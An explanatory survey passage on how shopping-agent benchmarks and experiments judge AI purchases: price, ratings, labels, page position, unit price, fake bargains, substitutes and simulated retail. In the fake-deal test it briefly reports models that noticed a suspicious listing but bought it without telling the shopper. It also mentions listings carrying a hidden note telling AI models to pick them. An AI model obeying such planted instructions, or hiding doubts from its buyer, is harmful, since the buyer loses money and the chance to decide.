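The rice cooker example tests quantity better than anything in the earlier benchmarks, because the right capacity follows from the size of the household, but it still concerns the size of one product and not how many to buy. Shopping Companion Bench counts products, but only to check that the agent recommends as many as the request calls for. Nine of GPT-5's 69 failures came from suggesting more than one product when the task required exactly one, though a buyer who wanted a choice would probably not mind. None of these checks would catch an agent that ordered a year's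 supply of something the household rarely uses.

Price gets less attention than it did in WebShop. Only 33 of EComAgentBench's 662 tasks include a budget, and the charger task isn't one of them. The monitor question doesn't include one either. One accepted answer shows 240 images a second, far more than the 144 required, and the buyer never gets to say whether the extra speed is worth paying for.

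AgenticShop includes price more consistently and notes that a budget may have to cover delivery. But its checklist has about 20 items, so each is worth only about 5% of the mark. If the budget is one checklist item, a product at twice the limit loses no more marks than one from a brand the buyer slightly dislikes. In WebShop's sneaker example, a product over the price ceiling lost a quarter of the marks.

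ShoppingComp also rules out some good advice. Its instructions forbid agents from combining products to meet a need, and give the example of suggesting a phone with a power bank to someone who wants very long battery life. The rule makes answers easier to check, but someone who is happy with their phone might do best to buy only the power bank.

As in WebShop, products that meet every requirement on the list get the same score regardless of price. A $140 rice cooker therefore scores as high as an equivalent $40 one, unless the buyer has set a price limit between the two.

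## Experiments on how agents choose between products

A rubric would give a $40 rice cooker and a $140 one the same score if both fit the request, but a choice experiment can show which one an agent would buy. Researchers offer an agent several products that all fit the request, randomly vary one feature, such as price or position on the page, and record how the agent's choice changes.

Researchers randomise prices, ratings and positions because products in a real shop differ in many ways at once. If an agent keeps buying a $40 lamp instead of a $25 one, it may be giving little weight to price, responding to the $40 lamp's better reviews, or favouring the top of the page, where that lamp is. Researchers can separate these explanations if they show the same lamps hundreds of times and vary each factor independently. They also don't have to decide in advance which lamp is the right choice.

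### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues describe ACES, a simulated shop they built for this kind of experiment. It shows an agent a page with eight products in two rows of four, and the agent has to buy one. The shop covers eight kinds of product, from toothpaste and staplers to washing machines, with listings based on real ones from Amazon. The agent doesn't have to browse or use filters, so trouble with the site's controls can't explain a poor choice, whereas in DeepShop it could.

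The team began with instructions that had only one right answer, such as buying the pink stapler, or buying a fitness watch for no more than $25. These resemble attribute-matching tasks, and they were trivial for most models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials.

The team then made all eight products identical except for price or rating, so the only sensible choice was the cheapest or the best-rated one. The table shows how often each model chose a different product. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

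| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | Prices a few cents apart | Prices far apart | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 4.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 15.1% |
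| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o is the clearest example of an agent that can pass a test and still miss better options. It always got the colour, brand and budget right, but it overlooked a 1% discount in a quarter of trials and a higher rating in nearly three-quarters.

Many of the price failures involved so little money that most buyers would forgive them, though. In the test with close prices, the team drew the prices at random with a standard deviation of 30 cents, so the two lowest were typically about 17 cents apart. GPT-4.1 failed that test 12.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the time when the prices were far apart. Claude Sonnet 4's 4.3% failure rate when the prices were far apart is harder to excuse, because the two lowest prices there typically differed by about 11% of the average price.

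The team read the models' explanations for their failures. Sometimes a model missed the difference and described all eight products as identical. Sometimes it identified the cheapest product but bought another, either without giving a reason or with one such as a preference for the "standard" price. That preference is a poor reason to turn down 10% off an identical stapler, although it can be wise to distrust a much larger discount.

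All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the team turned off extended reasoning where a model offered it. The team later reported that agents have improved on simple tests with one clearly best choice.

### How much a label is worth

Real products are rarely identical, so the main ACES experiment uses eight different ones. Besbes and colleagues randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and randomly added labels. The labels were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own recommendation) and a low-stock warning. They collected about 3,750 to 3,950 usable choices per model.

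To work out how much each feature counted, they fitted a conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to study choices like these. It gives every product on the page a number called its utility:

> utility = position effect + label effects + price weight × ln(price) + rating weight × rating + review weight × ln(number of reviews) + product constant

The natural logarithm, ln, makes a 10% price rise change utility by the same amount for a $5 stapler as for a $500 washing machine. The product constant covers everything the experiment didn't vary, such as the brand, the photo and the pack size. The chance that the agent buys a product is e raised to the product's utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products.

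For Claude Sonnet 4, the price weight was −1.623 and an "Overall Pick" label added 1.060. The value of the label in money is the price rise that would exactly cancel it out:

> 1.060 − 1.623 × ln(1 + rise) = 0
>
> rise = exp(1.060 ÷ 1.623) − 1 = 0.92, or 92%

A $20 lamp would therefore sell as well at about $38 with the label as at $20 without it. The table gives the price rise that each change to a listing would offset, calculated the same way.

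| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| First row instead of second | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |

These figures are averages from a formula that assumes the same price weight for every product. A buyer of a $500 washing machine might balk at a $460 premium for a label even if the formula predicts that the agent wouldn't.

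The labels were random, so they did not indicate quality in the experiment. In a real shop, an endorsement probably does carry some information, and people respond to endorsements too, so it is reasonable for an agent to give the label some weight. But a 92% premium is a lot to pay for the opinion of a shop that may earn a commission on the sale.

Choosing by position is harder to justify, because sellers can buy a place at the top of the page. A "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, but the better position that comes with an advertisement could outweigh this. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row.

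The order in which options are shown seems to affect some models much more than others. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* excludes models whose choices were so fixed that any preferences estimated from them would have been noise. Of the 23 remaining models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option close to half the time, as a model that ignored the order would. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose it 80.7% of the time, and the Qwen3 models only about 20%.

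The ACES results also show that testing an agent on identical products can overstate how much price affects its choices. When the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the one discounted by 10%. When they differed, the formula implies that a 10% price cut would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to only 11.6%, while an "Overall Pick" label would raise it to 24.3%.

The price weights still correspond to a fall in sales of roughly 1.6% to 2.2% for each 1% rise in price, which the team describes as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. The team also deliberately kept the request generic, so the agents knew nothing about the buyer. A person asked to buy "a lamp" with no further instructions might well put a good rating ahead of saving a few dollars.

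A buyer can have some success asking an agent to be thrifty, but can't rely on asking it to consider the whole page equally. When the team told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to "Overall Pick", but their preference for the top of the page barely fell. The agents also favoured certain positions when they read the products as a text list with no page layout, though the favoured position differed by model.

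A seller can also change an agent's choice by rewriting a product's description. The team had a language model rewrite the description of one product on the page, with instructions not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. In three-quarters of the cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but some gains were large. One brand of toilet paper gained 15.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1.

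Besbes and colleagues have since added Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to the models they test. They still report that models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, favour those the shop endorses and avoid sponsored ones, and that the effect of a product's position varies by model.

### Unit price and the cost of checking it

ACES shows the price of every product, but comparing prices for coffee or toilet paper also requires knowing how much is in each package. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied whether agents look up that amount. In their simulated shop, Tool-Lab, an agent has to request each fact about a product separately, so the researchers can see what it checked before choosing.

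In an experiment from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, eight language models shopped for coffee. Some were told to find the lowest price per weight, while others had a vaguer goal. Inspecting product details was free in some sessions and cost a simulated $10 per inspection in others. Market Business News, reporting on the October 2026 version of the paper, gives these figures for how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price.

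| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

The models could evidently divide a price by a weight, and when checking was free they usually did so without a specific instruction. The drop to 29% happened mainly because they often didn't request the package weight or the cents when the goal was vague and each inspection had a cost. An agent that knows the prices but not the weights can only compare the prices on the label, and the smallest pack often has the lowest price.

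Wadi and Ma acknowledge that separate fields for dollars and cents are unrealistic, so they repeated part of the test with the full price in one field. The models could still leave out the weight. This makes the result more convincing, because real product pages also tend to show the price prominently and the weight elsewhere.

The agents may not have been wrong to skip the weight, however. *Paying to Know* (2026), a paper on markets in which agents pay for product information, argues that an agent should stop buying facts once the next one is worth less than it costs. At $10 per weight, learning the weights of two bags of coffee would cost $20, which is probably more than the choice between them could save. If the buyer had to pay that money, choosing without the weights would be sensible. In that case, the models with a specific goal, which found the lowest unit price 83% of the time, may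 have spent more on inspections than they saved on coffee.

Checking a weight costs far less in practice. GPT-5.4's entire search through WebMall's four shops cost about $0.56 per task, so the 89% is probably a better guide to ordinary shopping than the 29%. The lower figure is still a warning to companies that limit how many pages their agents may open, since those agents may stop checking the weight. A test that charged agents a few cents to check it would show how readily they stop.

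Even an agent that always found the lowest unit price could buy the wrong quantity. Suppose a household uses 4 ounces of coffee beans a week and throws out any left after six weeks because they are stale. It can buy 12-ounce bags for $9 each or an 80-ounce bag for $40.

| | Two small bags | One large bag |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 24 oz | 80 oz |
| Total price | $18 | $40 |
| Unit price | 75 cents per oz | 50 cents per oz |
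| Coffee drunk in six weeks | 24 oz | 24 oz |
| Coffee thrown away | 0 oz | 56 oz |
| Cost of each ounce drunk | 75 cents | $1.67 |

The large bag costs a third less per ounce, but this household would pay more than twice as much for each ounce it drinks. A household that drinks 10 ounces a week should buy the large bag, because it would need five small bags, for $45, to replace it. The two options cost the same at about 9 ounces a week.

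An agent following the Tool-Lab instruction to find the lowest price per weight would buy the large bag for both households. Either size would satisfy a WebShop request for coffee beans under $50, whichever household made it. To get the quantity right, an agent would need to find out how much coffee the household drinks, by asking or by checking how often the household has ordered before.

### Bargains that are too good to be true

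An agent can compare prices well and still be wrong to trust the lowest one. In November 2026, the writer Manic tested this for the website No Hacks by having nine AI models shop for six kinds of Christmas present, including slippers, a scented candle and an air fryer. Search Engine Journal republished the results.

For each present, the models could choose from ten invented listings in the format that Shopify, a company that runs online shops, uses to send products to shopping agents. They could search the listings, ask the shopper a question, and buy. The listings were identical apart from one feature each, such as a higher rating, a lower price or a full refund. In half of the roughly 6,000 trials, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the usual one. For example, the fake candle cost $6 and had 5.0 stars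 from 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost between $24 and $40.

They bought the fake in 37% of 3,240 trials. The rate varied widely by model.

| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus, 0% | Claude Sonnet, 57% | Claude Haiku, 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 48% | GPT-6 Luna, 39% |

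Each company's top model fell for the fake least often, but Google's and OpenAI's mid-tier models did worse than their cheap ones. Claude Opus avoided the fake in all 360 of its trials. Manic's guess is that something in Opus's training explains this.

The listing would pass most of the automatic checks in the earlier benchmarks. For a request for a scented candle under $40, WebShop's formula would give the $6 candle both possible points, one for the attribute and one for the price. The candle would get a full score if its title were similar enough to the target's.

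Stricter conditions would make the problem worse. The fake listing easily meets a requirement like DeepShop's for at least 4.5 stars and 500 reviews. If the request also asked for the lowest price, the fake would be the only correct answer, and an agent that sensibly avoided it would fail. WebMall's cheapest-offer tasks would have the same problem if one of its shops contained such a listing. ShoppingBench's price floors would exclude the fake only if the floor were above its price.

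The models bought the fake 19% of the time when the shopper stated no preference, 40% when the shopper asked for the very best product, and 53% when the shopper asked for the best value. A shopper who asks for good value is probably trying to avoid wasting money, but here the request made a bad purchase much more likely.

The models also bought the fake more often when it came first in the list (65% of the time) than when it came anywhere else (34%). A cruder trick almost always failed. One listing in every set contained a hidden note telling AI models to choose it, and they chose it in only 14 of 6,156 trials.

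In 315 cases, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of them it bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet remarked that the low price of an air fryer could be a trap, but bought the air fryer after finding nothing else in the data to support this. The models asked a question in only 10 of the 315 cases, always about the size of the slippers. They had no way to investigate the seller, but they could have told the shopper about their doubts. Their failure to do so is stronger evidence of poor judgment than the purchases themselves.

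The agent should let the buyer decide whether to risk buying the $6 candle to save $18, which some buyers might do. If the candle turns out to be worthless, the buyer can still get a real one for $24. The expected cost of trying the fake first is $6 plus $24 times the chance that it is worthless, which is less than $24 as long as that chance is below 75%. This calculation leaves out the risk of giving card details to a dishonest shop, and the greater loss when a present never arrives shortly before Christmas.

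The experiment doesn't show whether the models chose the fake listing for its low price or its perfect rating, because it always had both. Manic concludes that the rating determines the choice, since the listing with 4.9 stars got 78% of purchases when there was no fake, while the one with a genuinely lower price got only 16%. ACES also found that a small difference in ratings can outweigh a large one in price. But the increase when the shopper asked for the best value suggests that price mattered too. Separating the two effects would require one listing with a suspiciously low price and an ordinary rating, and another with an ordinary price and a perfect rating.

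Manic's test isn't an academic study, and its invented listings made the fake stand out more than a skilled fraudster would want. Manic also tested the models directly rather than through the companies' own apps, which may add protections. However, the requests and answers are all public, so anyone can check the counts.

### When several answers are reasonable

Invented listings make an experiment easier to control but may leave out things that matter in a real shop. Another test in Search Engine Journal used real products from Shopify's catalogue. Its author ran six searches, such as "coffee beans" and "water bottle", saved the top 20 results for each, and had three Claude models choose from the same list 50 times. The models saw the search words but no budget or other preference.

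The three models didn't all share a favourite product in any of the six searches, but each was fairly consistent. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 chose its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 5 89% and Haiku 4.5 67%. For coffee, Haiku and Sonnet most often chose the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50, on the grounds that it was the safest choice for someone with no stated preference.

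Neither roast is a mistake, and an attribute check would rightly accept both, but the reasons behind a choice can still be worth examining. For the water bottle, Haiku and Sonnet usually chose one that the catalogue listed with 5.0 stars from 447,221 reviews. The seller's own page showed 6,537 reviews, and the catalogue's record for that colour gave 4.2 stars from 1,674. The information given to the models didn't reveal this discrepancy, but they relied on a number that a buyer would have had good reason to question.

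Opus never chose that bottle. In 222 of its 300 choices across the six searches, it described its pick as "safe" or "safest". The same habit might explain why Claude Opus avoided the fake Christmas deals, although the two may be different versions of the model. The habit also works against buyers with unusual tastes, because Opus tends to choose the general-purpose version of a product when buyers haven't said what they want.

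The ACES team found similar differences when it shuffled only the positions of the products and ran each category 1,000 times. Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some others, and a model update could change the favourites drastically. The team argues that shopping has no single right product, so shopping agents should not be compared using rankings based on tasks with objective answers. It proposes that developers or independent testers instead publish a profile of each agent, showing how strongly it responds to price, ratings, labels and position.

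This is a better approach for choices such as dark or medium roast. A buyer could use the profile to find an agent that cares about price as much as they do, which a single success rate can't show. But benchmarks shouldn't give up on right answers altogether. Nobody benefits from paying more for an identical stapler, and very few people would want the $6 candle if they knew it was fake. A benchmark can mark such choices as wrong without deciding how much everyone should care about price.

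ACES, Tool-Lab and the fake-deal study did not test people on the same choices, so it is unclear whether a person would have spotted the 1% discount more often than GPT-4o did, or bought fewer of the fake candles. ACES compares its agents only with earlier research on human shoppers, which used different products and pages.

ABxLab, a system from the MIT Media Lab, changes prices, ratings and nudges on the pages of a realistic shopping site. A nudge is a design choice that steers people without removing any options, such as a label that draws attention to one product. ABxLab has tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments, and it includes a human baseline. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which introduces ABxLab, cites earlier experiments in which nudges influenced agents significantly more than people.

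That is a reason for caution about agents that shop without supervision, but the human baseline isn't a standard of good buying, because people also favour products near the top of a page and those the shop endorses. An agent that chose exactly as people do could still overpay for a product because of its label.

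## When is a different product good enough?

Shops often don't have exactly what a buyer asked for, and an agent then has to decide whether something else will do. Counting shared attributes is a poor way to decide, because one missing attribute can matter more than all the others together.

Suppose someone with coeliac disease asks for a sliced, organic, gluten-free loaf for under $10. A sliced, organic wheat loaf that costs $5 would earn 0.75 under WebShop's formula, but it would make the buyer ill. Someone who asks for a warm sweater, though, may be just as happy with a fleece. If the fleece's title shares no noun with the target product's, WebShop's type factor cuts its reward to zero.

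### Amazon's four labels

*Shopping Queries Dataset* (Reddy, Màrquez and colleagues, 2022) describes a large set of hand-labelled Amazon search results. Under its definitions, wheat bread is irrelevant to the query "gluten-free bread", while a fleece is a substitute for "sweater".

The dataset has 2,621,738 judgments on 130,652 queries in English, Spanish and Japanese, or about 20 products per query. The queries come from real customers, but the team chose difficult ones, such as "energy bar without nuts". A smaller version with 48,300 queries leaves out the easier ones. At least three trained people looked at each product's Amazon page and gave the product one of four labels, and the dataset uses the majority label.

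The table applies the labels to the query "loose fit red dress shirt", an example from *Captions Are Worth a Thousand Words* (2024). The credit is what each label earns when a program ranks search results.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Credit | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Meets every specification in the query | Loose-fit red dress shirt | 1 | 65.2% |
| Substitute | Misses some specifications but can serve the same function | White dress shirt | 0.1 | 21.9% |
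| Complement | Doesn't answer the query but could go with a product that does | Black tie | 0.01 | 2.9% |
| Irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the query, or misses a central part of it | Water bottle | 0 | 10.0% |

The white shirt and the wheat bread each miss one part of the query, but the labellers marked the shirt as a substitute and the bread as irrelevant. They had to judge which parts of the query were central, and WebShop's formula cannot make that distinction.

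The annotators had to make that judgment from the few words of a search query. If two people search for a red shirt, a white one is fine for someone who needs to look smart at dinner but useless to a singer whose choir wears red. The white shirt gets the same label in both cases because the query is the same.

### How much credit should a substitute get?

The ranking score is called nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. In its usual form, it divides each product's credit by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by what the best possible order would have earned. Suppose a search returns one exact match and one substitute, and a program puts the substitute first:

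> best order: 1 ÷ log₂2 + 0.1 ÷ log₂3 = 1.063
>
> program's order: 0.1 ÷ log₂2 + 1 ÷ log₂3 = 0.731
>
> score: 0.731 ÷ 1.063 = 0.69

Other researchers have given the same labels different values. *RexBERT* (2026), which uses them to test how well models judge similarity, assigns 0.66 to a substitute and 0.33 to a complement. With those values, the same wrong order would score 0.91. In a version of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, only exact matches count as positive results. *PRECISE* (2026) discards substitutes and complements as ambiguous.

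None of these values comes from asking buyers how satisfied they would be. The 0.1 is reasonable for a search engine, because an exact match should come first when one is available. When no exact match exists, a program can still score 1 by putting the substitutes at the top, since nDCG compares its ranking only with the best possible ranking.

If an agent is asked to buy only a red shirt, and it buys the white one because the red has sold out, a flat credit of 0.1 scores that purchase almost as low as buying nothing. To measure how good the purchase was, a benchmark would have to account for what else was in stock.

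### Disagreement about substitutes

Reddy and colleagues checked the labels on 100 cases in each of three languages and agreed with 91% of them. In about half of the disagreements, or 13 or 14 of the 300 cases, the labellers had called a product a substitute and the team considered it irrelevant. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, it contained about 66 substitutes, and the team rejected roughly one in five of them. If it had the same mix as the smaller, harder version, the team rejected about one in eight.

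A majority vote doesn't correct this kind of error, because the labellers tended to make the same mistake of accepting too many products as substitutes. Agreement rose above 96% when the team looked only at whether a product was an exact match. Merging labels always raises agreement somewhat, but the pattern fits the team's explanation that it is hard to tell whether a missing feature is fundamental to the customer.

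*Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (Alvarez, Kallumadi and colleagues, 2026) separates substitution from compatibility and preference. Two products are substitutes if they perform the same function. Compatibility is whether a product works with what the buyer already owns, and preference is whether the buyer likes it. An Android phone case is a substitute for an iPhone case, for example, but an iPhone owner can't use it.

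Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, then judged 7,634 pairs of products. They found 54.2% of the pairs unrelated and marked 15.1% as impossible to assess, leaving about 31% as substitutes or complements. Alvarez and colleagues don't explain why so many pairs were impossible to assess. If the benchmark had forced assessors to choose a label for those pairs, it would have hidden the problem, and agents would have gained or lost marks based on guesses.

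Language models also often get these labels wrong. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Broad, Acting Fast*, tested Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025, on English-language pairs from Amazon's dataset. It chose the right label 59.4% of the time when its prompt included a few examples, and 70.2% after training. If the test pairs had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, a program that labeled every pair an exact match would have been right about 65% of the time.

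The trained model did learn something about the rarer labels. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts all four labels equally, was 51.9 out of 100, whereas always answering "exact" would score about 20. The model had less information than the labellers because it was given only the product's title. Stronger models given the whole page would probably do better, though errors in the labels limit how high any model can score.

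Qiu and colleagues also varied the model's prompts. On products from AliExpress, another online marketplace, it was good at spotting the wrong category when prompted to judge, as a shopper would, whether the product would serve its purpose. It was better at spotting the wrong brand or model when prompted to compare attributes one by one. The two approaches therefore seem to catch different mistakes, and an agent choosing a substitute needs both.

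### Which grocery replacements people accept

Supermarkets can provide a more direct test, because they regularly replace items that have run out and their customers can refuse the replacement. In the economics working paper *Steering Consumers' Learning*, Zeyveld (2024) analysed 122,489 replacements at a regional supermarket chain between 2020 and 2022. Shoppers ordered online and drove to the store to collect their groceries. A worker chose each replacement, and the shopper either paid the replacement's price or went without.

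Shoppers accepted 88.0% of the replacements for flavoured milk, 90.6% for frozen french fries and 85.0% for granola bars. The table shows how acceptance varied with what had changed.

| Product | Feature | Accepted if it matched the order | Accepted if it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French fries | Vegetable, such as potato or sweet potato | 90.8% | 69.1% |
| Flavoured milk | Flavour | 88.5% | 72.2% |
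| Granola bars | Chewy or crunchy | 85.8% | 74.6% |
| Flavoured milk | High protein or not | 88.3% | 78.0% |
| Granola bars | Calories, within 10% | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| French fries | Brand | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| Granola bars | Brand | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| French fries | Size, within 10% | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| Flavoured milk | Size, within 10% | 86.8% | 90.9% |

A different vegetable put off far more people than a different brand or size did. This is good evidence against giving every attribute the same weight. The last row looks odd, but Zeyveld suggests that milk replacements of a different size tended to match the order in other ways.

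The high acceptance rates are for swaps that a store worker had already judged sensible. When replacing fries, for instance, workers switched to a different vegetable less than 1% of the time. If an agent chose less carefully, its acceptance rate would probably be lower than nine in ten.

*Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock* (Hoang and Breugelmans, 2022), a peer-reviewed study, found much lower rates. In the study, 3,405 UK shoppers chose groceries in a simulated online shop, then learned that an item had run out. The shop randomly offered each shopper either another flavour from the same brand or the same flavour from another brand.

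| Product | All replacements | Same brand, different flavour | Same flavour, different brand | Bought before | Not bought before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 34% | 21% | 41% | 62% | 29% |
| Crisps | 55% | 35% | 65% | 81% | 49% |
| Frozen pizza | 70% | 63% | 79% | 88% | 64% |
| Margarine | 57% | 65% | 56% | 84% | 50% |
| Ketchup | 59% | 71% | 55% | 84% | 56% |

Flavour mattered more than brand for cereal, crisps and pizza, while brand mattered more for margarine and ketchup. A benchmark therefore can't use the same ranking of attributes for every product.

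Shoppers were 24 to 34 percentage points more likely to accept a replacement they had bought before. Zeyveld also found higher acceptance when they had previously bought the replacement's brand. An agent with access to past orders could use this information, which many shops seem to neglect. RetailWire's *How Can Substitutions Be Improved In Online Grocery?* (2025) reports a survey of 25 retailers in which half based replacements on the popularity or sales of similar items.

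The two studies' acceptance rates probably differ more because of the situation than because of the shoppers. It is easier to refuse an imaginary box of cereal than a real one at the store, because refusing the real one means going home without cereal. The simulation also picked replacements by a simple rule, whereas in Zeyveld's study, workers who could use their judgment picked them.

Neither study shows how much price matters. Hoang and Breugelmans found no significant effect of the price difference across their products, but their shoppers weren't spending money. Zeyveld's shoppers did spend money, but he compared the features of accepted and refused replacements, not their prices.

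The evidence on dietary needs is also thin. The closest evidence concerns protein and calories, and many people who care about those can accept a different product for a week, but someone with a nut allergy can't. An average acceptance rate for granola bars would obscure that person's needs because it would include thousands of shoppers who eat nuts. A survey in Supermarket News found that people were least willing to accept replacements for health care, beauty and pet products, and for meat, fish and deli food.

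Customers may accept a replacement and still be unhappy with it, as when someone who needs to cook dinner takes the wrong pasta. *Navigating online order fulfillment failures*, a study of online grocery orders, found that unfulfilled items delayed a customer's next order by 7.22% on average. Substitutions recovered some of the lost sales but often made the delay longer.

### Testing an agent's choice of substitute

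Together, these data could support a better test than comparing titles. A benchmark could give an agent a real order with one item out of stock, along with the shopper's past purchases and the products still available. The agent would then choose a replacement or leave the item out. Unlike WebMall's substitute tasks, this would test whether the agent can judge when to offer an alternative.

A store's records show the shopper's answer only for the replacement the worker offered. If the worker offered chewy granola bars and the agent would have offered crunchy ones, nobody knows whether the shopper would have taken the crunchy ones. Experiments like Hoang and Breugelmans's help because they offer different kinds of replacement at random, but they would need real purchases to show how people respond to price.

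Amazon's labels cover far more products than the grocery studies, so a benchmark could use them to rule out replacements that don't serve the same function. But they aren't enough to choose among the remaining products, because the label definitions don't mention price and the published data don't include it. The labels also don't reflect how much a household needs. For the query "coffee beans", a 12-ounce bag and an 80-ounce bag would both be exact matches, however much coffee the household drinks.

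The right choice also depends on what a mistake would cost the buyer. Suppose a suitable replacement is worth $4 more to them than its price, while an unsuitable one costs them $6 in time and postage to return. If p is the chance that the replacement is suitable, buying it without asking makes sense only when:

> 4 × p > 6 × (1 − p), or p > 60%

If we take acceptance as a rough measure of suitability, the supermarket's milk replacements would easily pass this test and the simulated shop's cereal replacements would fail it. Supermarket shoppers can refuse a replacement with almost no trouble, so a worker can reasonably offer one with a much lower chance of being accepted. For the buyer with coeliac disease, the wrong loaf might do harm equivalent to $400, and the agent would need to be 99% sure. It would do better to ask the buyer, or to leave out the bread if it gets no answer.

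## What happens when agents spend money

An agent that buys the wrong product in a benchmark loses marks, but nobody pays for the product or has to use it. Researchers have also tested agents whose purchases have consequences, first in simulated businesses and then with real goods and money. If an agent running a shop pays too much or buys too many items, the shop's balance reflects it, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many marks to deduct for each mistake.

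### A year in charge of a shop

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 18 language models in charge of a simulated online retail business. Each model did five runs of 365 simulated days, starting each run with ¥100,000. It could keep up to four shops open at once, and had to haggle with suppliers, decide how much to stock, set prices, ship orders and handle returns. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers are real or modelled on data from Taobao and Tmall, two marketplaces owned by Alibaba. Most of the team works for Alibaba, which also made four of the 18 models.

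A formula decides how many units of a product customers want each day:

> units wanted = base demand × price × weekend × promotion × season × events × reputation × room in the category × room in the shop

The agent sells that number or its stock, whichever is lower. The last two factors shrink as the agent lists more competing products. For one accessory on a Saturday during a promotion, the other factors came to about 128 units, but these two cut that to 9. An agent that had stocked 128 units would have had nearly all of them left unsold.

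For each product, a supplier has an opening quote and a hidden floor, the lowest price it will accept. One supplier, Ridge Express, quoted ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75, and its floor was ¥101.27. Fixed rules determine every price and concession, and a language model only puts them into words, so an agent can't persuade a supplier to sell below its floor.

The return rate depends on the type of product, whether the goods are defective, how far the price exceeds the market price, and how fast the agent ships. If an item's return rate is normally 10%, charging 30% more than the market price raises it to 15%, and slow shipping then raises it to 19.5%. The agent refunds the customer and has to store the returned item until someone else buys it.

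### What a bad order costs

The main score is the agent's closing assets, which are its bank balance plus any revenue it hasn't yet withdrawn from the sales platform. Unsold stock isn't counted. Suppose 60 customers will buy an item at ¥200. Ignoring fees, storage and returns, the agent's order affects its closing assets as follows.

| Order | Cost | Sales | Units left over | Change in closing assets |
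|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units at ¥120 | ¥7,200 | ¥12,000 | 0 | +¥4,800 |
| 60 units at ¥150 | ¥9,000 | ¥12,000 | 0 | +¥3,000 |
| 100 units at ¥120 | ¥12,000 | ¥12,000 | 40 | 0 |

Paying ¥30 too much per unit costs the agent ¥1,800. Ordering 40 units too many costs it ¥4,800, even at a good price. WebShop would have scored all three orders the same if ¥150 was under the price ceiling.

Counting stock as worthless is harsh, because a real shop still owns its stock after closing its books on 31 December. The rule favours agents that stop buying near the end of the year, whereas a business that reopens in January would keep buying.

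The agent can also run out of cash while making a profit. It pays for stock immediately, but the platform holds the revenue for nine days after the agent ships an order, and the agent then has to withdraw it. In one example, the agent spends ¥2,447 on 40 accessories and receives its first cash from them on day 16. The run ends in bankruptcy if the bank balance is negative for ten consecutive days.

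### What the models got wrong

The table shows averages over five runs for seven of the models. "Bargaining" is the share of the gap between the market price and the supplier's minimum price that the agent won in deals with honest suppliers. "Lost to fraud" is the share of the agent's spending that went to dishonest suppliers.

| Model | Closing assets | Bargaining | Lost to fraud | Bankrupt runs |
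|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 67% | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 77% | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 70% | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 71% | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 81% | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | 66% | 12.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 63% | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

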